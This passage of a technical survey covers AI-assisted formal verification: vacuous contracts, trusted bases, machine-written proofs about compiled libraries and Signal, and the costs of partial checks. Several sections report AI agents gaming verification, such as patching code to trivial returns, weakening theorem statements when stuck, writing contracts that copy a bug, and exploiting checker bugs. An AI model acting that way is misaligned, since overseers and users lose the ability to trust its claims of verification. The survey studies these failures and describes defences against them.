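Another of their examples resembles the wrong copy. The request is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract makes the result equal to `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which drops the last element. Dafny accepts a program that does the same. If a model wrongly treated the length byte as the start of the payload, it could generate the wrong copy and then the matching clause `out[i] = msg[i]`. The proof above would succeed with that one change. All 182 faulty examples in the Dafny part of their test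 set verify by design, so this doesn't show how common such faults are.

### *Verified but Vacuous*: acceptance, reference and fidelity

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single success rate combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proved postcondition refers to a written specification, and whether that specification captures the user's requirement.

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification defines a predicate `MaxCorrect`. If the function has no postcondition, the verifier can accept it without using that predicate. If the postcondition is `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate requires only a non-negative result, the verifier can accept a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

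The researchers automate the check for the second question. In the systems they consider, one Dafny file holds the specification and another holds the implementation. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions uses a function or predicate from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only inspects the text's structure.

They applied the check to the reproduced Dafny method described earlier, using Claude Opus 4.7 and ten attempts per task:

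| Python task set | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The method's prompt puts sample inputs and expected outputs into `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs. A program that passes verification may therefore still give wrong outputs for the sample inputs.

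The 1.9% doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs, for two reasons that Vempaty and colleagues point out. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fully describes a function that doubles a number, but it fails the check because it names nothing from the specification file. A postcondition that uses a predicate from that file passes even if the predicate is always true. The 5.3% of programs with any postcondition is a better upper limit on how many had a proved result at all, and it is still very low. The study used one model and can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, so these rates describe this method and may not hold for generated Dafny in general.

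#### Fully verified programs that fail tests

The researchers' own system, VCG, rejects any component that fails the reference check. They used it to write Rust programs in which every component had a Dafny proof, then ran hidden tests. On the MBPP-Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the LeetCode part of the VeriContest benchmark.

A weak specification is one likely reason for a failed test, but the fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that passes data in and out, the way the components fit together, or the test itself. Vempaty and colleagues didn't trace each failure to a cause. The figures still matter to a user, because the delivered program gave a wrong answer or none, whichever part was at fault.

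Passing the tests didn't mean the specification was good, either. The researchers directly tested the contracts of 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that had passed. One check turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. Only 535, or 40.7%, passed the full set of checks. Many correct programs thus came with a proof of something weaker than, or different from, what the task required.

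### Contracts that copy the program's mistakes

A faithful contract should make the proof fail when the program has a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 500 correct and 903 wrong human-written solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. Each model received a problem and one solution, and wrote a contract for Frama-C's WP to prove. The models weren't told whether the solution worked. The last column below shows how many contracts described the bug as if it were the requirement. The other wrong programs that passed had contracts too weak to expose the bug.

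| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Wrong programs verified (of 903) | Wrong programs whose contract copied the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 83 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 69 | 36 |

WP verified 462 programs in total, and 185 of them (40%) were wrong. That share depends on the test set, which has almost two wrong programs for every correct one. If the set had equal numbers of each, the same verification rates would make about 27% of the verified programs wrong, or 13% for GPT-5.5. Verification here is therefore evidence that a program is correct, but far weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests.

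Most wrong programs failed verification, but often for reasons unrelated to the bug. Many contracts contained syntax errors. Others couldn't be proved but also didn't match the requirement, and they accepted most of the programs' wrong outputs when the researchers ran them on test cases. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a contract that matched the requirement and could expose the bug, and this share barely differed between models.

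#### Why the contract that is easier to prove can be worse

On correct programs, the models got more proofs when given only the code (22.7%) than when also given the problem (18.5%). In one task, a program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a growing diamond shape. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and WP proved it at once. When also given the problem, it defined the shape layer by layer, as the problem does, and WP couldn't prove that the code's formula matches that definition.

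The copied formula would have verified just as easily if it had been wrong. Choosing between contracts by how often they verify therefore tends to favour those that repeat the code. Choosing input ranges in EVIDENT by how many warnings they cleared would likewise favour narrow ones.

Feedback from the verifier has a similar weakness, because a failed proof can mean either that the contract is wrong or that the program has a bug. An agent that assumes the contract is wrong may remove the part that exposed the bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a system that lets a model revise its contract and asks another model when to stop. Across the three models, it raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful contract from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, however, the share was highest after one revision and then fell.

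#### How far these results go

The researchers classified most contracts by running them on test cases, and these classifications agreed only moderately with human judgement. They could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's contracts for wrong programs, and some of those contracts may be faithful. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode and gave each solver 30 seconds, so newer models with more time should do better. But the problem statements are more exact than most requests to a coding agent.

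One comparison in the paper understates how well formal verification did. HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language, judged correctness with a balanced accuracy of 91% using GPT-5.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and wrong programs, so guessing would give 50%. The contract method scored only 26%, but that score counts a wrong program as misjudged whenever its contract was unfaithful, even if the proof failed and the program was rejected. If every failed proof counts as a rejection, the figures in the table give the contract method about 61% with GPT-5.5. HoarePrompt is still clearly better for judging these programs quickly, but its answer is a model's judgment, which can't be checked the way a proof can.

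### Incomplete contracts and ways to find them

Empty contracts are rare when contracts are explicitly requested. Of 7,081 verified Rust programs in *VerusEval*, only 104 had a precondition that no input satisfies or a postcondition that every output satisfies. Incomplete contracts were much more common. One function should return a shortest list from a collection, but its contract requires only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow [9].

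Tests with known right and wrong outputs rejected 23.6% of the verified programs. Among those that passed, the tool could prove only 63.2% of the contracts equivalent to a reference contract. The true share may be higher, because a failed equivalence proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 reference contracts for review and judged 36 to be probably defective, so the contract supplied with a benchmark is not always a reliable standard for the generated one.

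*claimcheck* presents a method for checking contracts that have no reference to compare against. One model translates the contract into English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. The request is hidden from the first model because a model that has just read "remove the front element" tends to read that meaning into the contract. In the main test on Dafny, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty contracts. It missed about one in twenty, which is too many for it to replace human review of an important contract. Its advantage over a single, well-instructed model also almost disappeared with the strongest judge tested. The translation still gives the reviewer a short English text to read, which helps when the contract is full of quantifiers.

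### The trusted base

Even if the contract for `decode` is exactly right and WP proves that the code meets it, the result holds for the running program only if everything else it depends on, called the *trusted base*, is also right. The trusted base includes WP itself, along with the Why3 platform and at least one external prover, which WP needs according to Frama-C's manual. It also includes the C compiler, the operating system and the processor, although a proof about the compiled machine code can remove the compiler.

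Proof tools differ in how much code their users must trust. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a comparison of verified programs in several languages, contrasts Dafny with Lean. Dafny relies on Z3, a large solver with a known history of bugs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof, so a mistake in the tools or models that produced the proof can't make a false theorem pass.

A small kernel doesn't help if the theorem is about a program other than the one that runs. AI models can now rewrite existing code in Lean and prove theorems about the new version. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that the rewritten version may leave out an error path without affecting the proofs. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their point is sound. In one case they cite, researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd implements the Raft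 protocol, and Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper instead. So the translation is also part of the trusted base, and running both versions on the same inputs is a sensible way to test it.

#### A buffer overflow beneath a verified zlib

Code written in Lean from the start avoids the translation problem. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems, for data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, is

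decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so the round trip alone doesn't establish that lean-zip compresses anything or that other programs can read its files. The project also has proofs about the compression format and its checksums.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) is a first-hand account of an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't give up on seeing that the code was verified, then let the agent attack what was left. In almost 106 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an excellent result for a kind of program that has often had them.

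It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To create a byte array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header to the requested size. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes leads to

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 23 (modulo 2⁶⁴)

A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header can make the runtime allocate 23 bytes, and the program then reads file data into that block as if it were enormous. The kernel had checked the proofs correctly, but Lean's proofs assume that the runtime behaves correctly. Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1 on April 14 and added checks to related allocations, so that a similar mistake would stop the program instead of corrupting memory.

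The agent also crashed lean-zip by making it request more memory than the machine had. This fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which has no theorems proved about it and never compares the size given in the header with the size of the file. The ZIP file that overflows the runtime's buffer exploits the same unchecked size. A proof that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have run on the faulty runtime.

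#### Earlier evidence from distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, had already found a similar pattern. They spent more than eight months examining three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that groups of servers keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs. Eleven affected the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and other resources, three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

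Most of the eleven bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the verified code ran. Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system to return a client's entire request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Code generated from a verified function ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

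IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Researchers switched off the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee and that they had known about the gap. An application developer could still have wrongly assumed the guarantee.

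A bug in IronFleet's build program made it accept any program, even one that asserted `false`. The build program read Dafny's output to check whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped at the line that reported no errors and missed a later line stating that the prover had crashed. A script or coding agent that searches a log for a success message can make the same mistake. Running it on a deliberately false assertion is a quick way to test for this.

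The researchers looked specifically for bugs in how the three systems implemented their protocols and found none. They counted 12 such bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified systems. They caution against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs deeper in the trusted base because they concentrated on source code and specifications. Their testing toolkit, which leaves the verified code alone and mainly tests its connections to everything else, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

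## Large machine-written proofs about compiled programs

A deductive proof has no unwinding bound, but it may still cover only part of what users expect from a program. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the security company Zellic each published proofs that language models had written or helped write about compiled programs. These proofs reason about individual machine instructions, so they also cover compiler mistakes. Each holds only for a particular executable on a particular model of a computer.

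### From a fuzz test to a theorem

OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google, tests open-source libraries on huge numbers of random inputs. Each project supplies *entry points*, short functions that receive some bytes and pass them to the library. An entry point for `decode` could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    uint8_t out[16];
    if (size == 0 || size <= data[0]) return 0;   /* too short */
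    decode(data, size, out);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls a library's entry-point function with one input after another. Anthropic and its partner Theorem instead had the model Claude prove that 239 such functions, across 123 libraries, never crash. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain how their pipeline, OSS-Verify, does this without a hand-written specification.

A compiler first combines the library and the entry point into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. The pipeline adds a formal description of the processor and of a Linux process, then generates a theorem that amounts to

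**∀d ( |d| < 64 MB ⇒ every run of the executable on input d ends normally )**

A Claude agent then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that relies on a small kernel, as Lean does.

#### What "no crash" includes

In machine code, `out[16]` is just another address on the stack. The processor would carry out the out-of-bounds write, and the program might well exit normally afterwards, so a theorem about crashes could fail to rule out the overflow.

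The pipeline therefore builds C and C++ code with sanitizers, as OSS-Fuzz does. One of them, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each array with forbidden bytes and inserts a check before each memory access. If `decode` receives 18 bytes starting with 17, it tries to write to a forbidden byte, so the check stops the program. The theorem is then false for the original `decode`, so the agent can't prove it.

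A failed assertion also counts as a crash. Some entry points compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original, so the theorem covers that round trip. Lim and colleagues state the property as normal termination, which also rules out the earlier repair that made `decode` loop forever. The version that copies the wrong bytes would still pass, because the entry point above never reads `out`.

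The definition of a memory error depends on what the sanitizers can detect. AddressSanitizer normally doesn't detect a write that runs from one field of a structure into the next, because the whole structure is valid memory. If `out` were a field followed by at least 239 bytes of other fields, the overflow in `decode` would stay inside the structure, and the theorem could be true of the defective function.

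### The conditions on the theorem

The 64 MB limit on input size works like an input assumption in a harness. The agent has to reason about loops in general and can't copy their bodies millions of times, so the limit isn't an unwinding bound. It is far larger than the 10-element buffer in Kani's tutorial, but some bugs need even more data. If a library stores a file's size in a 32-bit number, the number wraps around only when the file reaches 4 GB, which the theorem doesn't cover. According to Lim and colleagues, the limit is a parameter that can be raised, though the agent then has to redo the proof.

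The **entry point**, or harness, determines which functions run, in what order and with which arguments. The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, about two each, so much of a library's code may never run under any of them.

**The processor and the operating system.** The environment model consists of the formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process. The theorem covers every operating system response and every memory layout that the model allows. For example, if the modelled kernel can refuse a request for memory, the proof covers the failed allocation, which a `malloc` stub that always succeeds would hide.

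The modelled process has a single thread, so the theorem doesn't cover a race in which one thread changes the length byte while another is reading it. The model also assumes static linking, which copies all the library code into the executable, whereas most installed programs load shared libraries when they start.

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a shared C library. The proof is still good evidence about those installations, because a missing length check in the source code usually causes an overflow on any processor. It is weaker evidence about code that differs between processors, such as the x86 assembly code in many libraries, which a RISC-V build leaves out.

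### 180 million lines of proof

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A typical executable has about 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. For comparison, Lim and colleagues cite a figure of about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took two person-years to build.

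Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines, because the kernel checks them. But generating the proofs takes many tokens, and Lim and colleagues list this first among the things to improve.

The agents also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach because it works best with small, fast tests. A proof attempt can find these bugs because it has to account for every input size up to the limit.

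#### Proofs about patched libraries

If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched executable. Some of the finished proofs are therefore about patched code, not the release that contained the bug. Users benefit only after the maintainers adopt the patch or fix the bug another way.

Patching also lets the agent cheat. It could make `decode` return 0 immediately, which would make the new theorem easy to prove. The pipeline discourages this by penalising patches and by giving extra credit for a proof of which inputs a patch affects. A good patch for `decode` changes the outcome only for messages with a length byte above 16, while returning 0 immediately changes it for almost every message. The pipeline also logs all patches for an audit. That audit deserves more of a reviewer's time than the proofs do, because a proof can be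 valid even when a patch has removed useful behaviour.

### A library bug outside the theorem

Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzzing themselves, object to using fuzz entry points as specifications. A fuzz entry point has to run quickly and reach a lot of code, but it need not cover every way other programs may call the library.

Their example is a library that reads a block of data in pieces. A caller opens a stream, reads from it as often as necessary and closes it. Simplified and with different names, the read function does this:

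```c
size_t limit = s->size;            /* should be s->size - s->pos */
if (count > limit) count = limit;
memcpy(dst, s->bytes + s->pos, count);
s->pos += count;
```

Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a caller requests 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40 and should stop after 24 bytes. The code compares the request with the stream's full size instead of the 24 bytes left, so it copies all 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

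The entry point in the example opens the stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. The position is always 0 during that read, so the faulty limit equals the correct one. The theorem is true for every input up to 64 MB, but the bug remains for any program that reads twice. Allowing larger inputs wouldn't expose it, because no input can make this entry point read a second time.

This example is constructed, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have such bugs. But the gap affects any library that keeps state between calls, such as a parser, a decompressor or one that handles encrypted connections.

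#### Harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls

Lim and colleagues propose *verification harnesses*, which treat the input bytes as a list of instructions. One byte might mean "open" and another "read 40 bytes". A proof for all inputs then covers every sequence of calls the harness can produce, including two reads in a row.

The harness keeps track of whether a stream is open and skips calls that break the library's rules, because a crash caused by reading from a closed stream would be the caller's fault. Language-model agents extract these rules from the code and documentation. They write the rules about order, such as "no read comes before an open", in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Such harnesses can enforce only rules that a finite sequence of calls can break. They can't enforce "every stream is eventually closed", because the caller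 could always close the stream later.

The rules need as much care as any other input assumption. An agent that studied the faulty read function might conclude that callers may read only once per stream, and a harness with that rule would hide the bug again. The researchers checked their harnesses by hand and released them for 29 libraries as challenges, because a prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and the state each call leaves behind.

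### Results about correct output

Anthropic's project also includes proofs of functional correctness, a separate and stronger result. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, which specifies the zlib data format.

For its other result, the project used AI to generate new code, an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. A proof in the deductive tool Verus shows that the interpreter follows a specification of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. This proof is about source code, so, unlike the Rocq proofs, it leaves the Rust compiler in the trusted base.

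It also needs a correct formal description of Python, and the verifier cannot compare that description with CPython. The researchers tested the match by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This is strong evidence for the features that the random programs use, but weaker evidence for combinations of features that the generator seldom produces.

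### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

A messaging program could encrypt every message with an all-zero key and never crash. Proving that an encrypted messenger is secure therefore requires a specification that mentions attackers and secrets.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe such a proof for `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The proof is about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones. It covers PQXDH, the handshake in which two people agree on their initial keys, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing those keys during a conversation. Both are designed to resist quantum computers. The agents proved four kinds of property:

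- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker can't learn the key agreed in the handshake.
- **Authentication:** a message that appears to come from a contact really does.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged new ones.

The paper contains both symbolic and computational proofs. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable without the right key. A computational proof treats messages as bits and the attacker as a program with limited computing power, and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks. Computational proofs therefore assume that the building blocks are hard to break, which the no-crash theorems don't need to assume.

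#### Who writes the specification

AlphaProof Code separates the agent that writes the specification from the agents that prove it. A person guides the specification agent, which works in Lean. A team of autonomous agents then searches for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. A prover agent that gets stuck therefore can't weaken the statement. Some agents in the earlier studies did this when a proof failed, and the resulting proofs were useless.

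The separation doesn't help if the approved specification is wrong. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, but the trusted lines would still fill a book of about 500 pages. Some of them describe the processor, so other projects could reuse them and share the work of checking them.

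Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried the method on historical bugs, which tests a specification the way replay tests a harness.

The published line counts differ, possibly because they include different files. DeepMind's announcement of the same work, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines". Neither count measures how much the proof guarantees, since a clumsy proof of a weak theorem can also be very long.

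#### What the Signal proof leaves out

The proof applies to `libsignal` code that nobody modified for the purpose, a clear advantage over a theorem about a patched library. But it also needs a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a compiled test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proof excludes, among other things, group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side-channel attacks.

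Key generation and side channels are the most worrying exclusions. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them even if the protocol code worked perfectly. A side channel leaks information through something like running time. A program can return the right output and still take slightly longer for some keys than for others, and a model that describes only the results of instructions doesn't represent that timing difference.

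The Signal proof revealed no new flaws in the parts of `libsignal` it covered, while OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs in the libraries it checked. This difference doesn't make the Signal work less valuable, because experts had already examined `libsignal` closely, and a clean result backed by a proof is better for users than a list of repairs.

### An x86 program from start to exit

Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Zellic and its partner V12 started the project in mid-September 2026 and published this research preview on October 30.

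The program includes glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, while OSS-Verify used the simpler library musl. Leip estimates that a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, as one with musl on RISC-V. During start-up, glibc also selects versions of common functions that suit the processor. One such function is `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The version selected for the team's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions with four jumps.

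The proof follows the process from the system call that starts it, through start-up, memory allocation, input and output, to the call that ends it. It shows that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way, on several assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in the team's virtual machine.
- The kernel supplies either the same small helper library as on the team's system or none.
- The kernel never refuses a request for memory.
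- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- No one has changed glibc's tuning options.

The proof makes a few more assumptions of this kind. The one about the processor is easy to break without noticing. If an administrator moves the program to a newer machine, glibc may select another version of `strcmp`, which the proof doesn't cover. The assumption about memory amounts to assuming that allocation never fails.

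The theorem also allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, although it limits what the process may print before that happens. This exception is sensible for a security property because a program that never reaches `main` has usually done no harm. But a program that always crashed during start-up would vacuously satisfy the part of the theorem about `main`. Running the program once and seeing it reach `main` rules that out. Someone who needs the program to be always available would want a stronger theorem.

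### What proving the binary removes from the trusted base and adds to it

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Normal exit, with no memory error or failed assertion that the executable's checks detect | Secrecy and authentication properties of the Signal protocol | Every run that reaches `main` ends as specified |
| Program and inputs | 239 fuzz entry points, all inputs under 64 MB | Test program for one-to-one sessions and messages | One program, all runs that meet the listed assumptions |
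| Platform | RISC-V, one thread, static linking with musl | AArch64 | x86, one specific processor, one thread, static linking with glibc |
| Trusted parts | Entry points, theorem statements, models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq | About 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics, Lean | Theorem statement, models of x86 and Linux, Lean |

A proof about the executable removes the compiler and the libraries copied into the executable from the trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an overflow in the runtime used by a verified compression program. A no-crash theorem about the compiled program would have covered the runtime, and the agent could not have proved it for any entry point that passed the malicious file to the archive reader.

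Leip adds that machine code is simpler to model than a programming language, because the effect of most instructions is fixed, while C leaves many situations undefined. But machine code has no notion of an array, so OSS-Verify needs sanitizers. The compiler inserts the sanitizers' checks, so part of the compiler has to be trusted again. If the compiler left out the check before the write in `decode`, the executable might never crash, and the theorem could be true despite the overflow.

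A proof about a compiled program needs a model of the processor and the operating system, and a mistake in that model can affect every program proved with it. The proof also applies only to one particular compiled file. Compiling the same source with another compiler version produces different instructions and requires repairing or replacing the proof.

Rocq can list a theorem's dependencies, which gives readers a practical way to find out what they have to trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses this feature on its proof of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The project has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq, and tools generated about a fifth of them. Most of the lines only help to prove the theorems. The paper uses Rocq to list the definitions that appear, directly or indirectly, in the theorems' statements, because a mistake in one of those could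 change what the theorems mean.

The xv6 proof also goes beyond the single-threaded processes in the table. Its models include a disk and other devices, and one of its theorems states that the file system stays consistent across all concurrent executions and all crashes. So the other projects are restricted to one thread because they haven't got further yet, and future versions could lift that restriction.

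Every proof in the table also depends on its proof checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug in Lean that let a bogus few-line proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate of 4.34.0. People proving things honestly rarely stumble on such bugs, but a team of agents is more likely to, because it tries millions of proof steps and succeeds whenever the checker accepts the result. The AlphaProof Code and Zellic proofs rely on Lean, and both teams have published their proof files, so anyone can run them again with a corrected version of Lean.

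## Costs, and when a partial check is worth more than a full proof

Language models can now write proofs that would once have taken experts years, so more teams can choose between a partial check and a full proof. A *partial check* is a bounded check, or one that covers only runtime errors. A *full proof* is a deductive proof of functional correctness. The full proof gives the stronger guarantee, but the team might prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere.

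### Five kinds of cost

**Writing the specification.** A check for runtime errors needs very little specification. A full proof needs a contract, and even the one for `decode` had several clauses. Larger components are harder to specify. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before proving anything, the team has to decide whether it cares about memory safety or the order in which items leave the queue, whether allocation can fail, and which operations other threads can't interrupt.

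One cost of verification is writing the harness or proof. The harness for `decode` is a few lines long. For the timekeeping library hifitime, Delmas and colleagues needed 1,674 lines of harness code for about 9,500 lines of program, which is 18%, though they report 22%. They cite about five lines of proof per line of program for Verus, a deductive tool.

**Machine time.** Most bounded checks finish within a minute or so. For machine-written proofs, the main expense is the tokens that the agents use.

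Skipping the review of a check's assumptions can waste all the other work. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* describes an existing harness for the operating system FreeRTOS that fixed the packet length at an invalid value. The check reported no errors but reached only 10.76% of the code.

**Repairing the proof after a change.** Suppose a new version of the protocol uses two bytes for the length, so the payload starts at the third byte. The harness for the repaired `decode` still works unedited. The contract and the loop invariant have to change, because both state where each byte comes from. In a larger program, as Tweag (2026) points out, a small change to a data type can affect many proofs, which makes maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof.

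### How well unit proofs find known defects

The best measurements of how much work a partial check takes and what it finds come from *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, the study of 89 recreated memory-safety defects in embedded operating systems. A *unit proof* is a harness plus its loop bounds and stand-ins for missing functions. One researcher chose the functions and recreated the defects, usually by removing the check that had fixed them. Others wrote 73 unit proofs without knowing what the defects were.

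The writers followed a fixed procedure in which they set every loop bound to 1 and raised it only where the checker couldn't otherwise reach some code. They then added assumptions until no unexplained violations remained, and reported a defect if a caller could break one of those assumptions. But they knew that each function had once had a defect, which may have made them more persistent.

The unit proofs exposed 66 of the 89 defects (74%), and changes to the proofs exposed eight more, bringing the total to 83%. The abstract attributes all eight to larger bounds, but the detailed results show that only four needed a larger loop bound. One needed a longer string, and three needed another source file included in the check.

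Most of the defects that depended on bounds involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The checker had already reached the copying line, so the procedure gave the writers no reason to raise the bound, even though the overflow happens in a later iteration. A bound of 8 hid the overflow in `decode` in the same way. An unwinding assertion would have exposed the problem in both cases.

Writing a unit proof took a median of 72 minutes. The mean is given as 87 minutes in the paper's abstract but 82 in its results. It covers only the last 21 proofs, written after the researchers had practised on 52 others, and excludes the initial set-up for each operating system. The researchers calculate that an engineer could verify about 1,200 lines a day, assuming eight uninterrupted hours and no discussions with the code's developers.

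The 19 new defects are a good argument for the method. If all 73 proofs had taken 82 minutes each, the work would have taken about 100 hours, or a little over five hours per new defect. The true figure is probably higher, since no one timed the earlier proofs. By publication, developers had fixed five of the defects, all rated high severity. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its own team had already verified the functions in question.

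Memory safety takes relatively little work to check because a stand-in rarely has to behave like the real function. Of the 113 stand-ins in the study, 76% only returned a value of the right type. Automation can also replace much of the manual work. *AutoSOUP*, which generates its own unit proofs, verified 93% of its targets.

### Amazon's experience with proofs in continuous integration

*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon Web Services added CBMC proofs to continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every proposed code change. Its main example is the C library aws-c-common. One engineer and two interns verified 171 entry points in 24 weeks, with unwinding assertions switched on, which works out to about two person-days per entry point.

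An average harness had only 20 lines, about the same as in the study of embedded systems, so the two days can't have gone mainly into typing. The Amazon team also had to agree on specifications with the developers, build shared helper code and write patches. In one case, the developers argued at length about whether an empty list may have a pointer that isn't null. They only had to settle this once, because the answer applied to every function that uses the list.

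The team found 83 issues, and the developers accepted a fix for every one. Two issues were of high severity, 31 medium and 50 low. If all the project's work is counted as finding the medium- and high-severity issues, each one took a little over two person-weeks. But the same work also produced proofs that run again whenever the code changes.

By the time of Tuttle's talk *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, more than 20 Amazon developers had written over 800 memory-safety proofs in more than 18 projects. Continuous integration ran up to 6,000 proofs a day. A record from the UK's 2021 research assessment, *Code Level Model-Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, reports more than 5,000 runs a day.

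Chong and colleagues left open who would maintain the proofs once the verification team had moved on. In *CBMC: Software Verification from Bug Finding to Proofs of Correctness*, an interview with Junges (2025), Michael Tautschnig of Amazon describes unit proofs that still run on every code change. He says they cover all inputs and executions "up to the loop bound", and that a failure gives the developer a counterexample. The practice has lasted, but the interview gives no figures for the cost of repairs.

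Even a quick check can become too slow as a project grows. Of 158 automatically generated harnesses for hifitime, 57 exceeded a 60-second limit because each one unrolled the same loop inside a different caller. Delmas and colleagues solved this by proving a contract for the function with the loop and using that contract when checking the callers. A project may therefore need some of the methods of a full proof to keep its partial checks fast enough.

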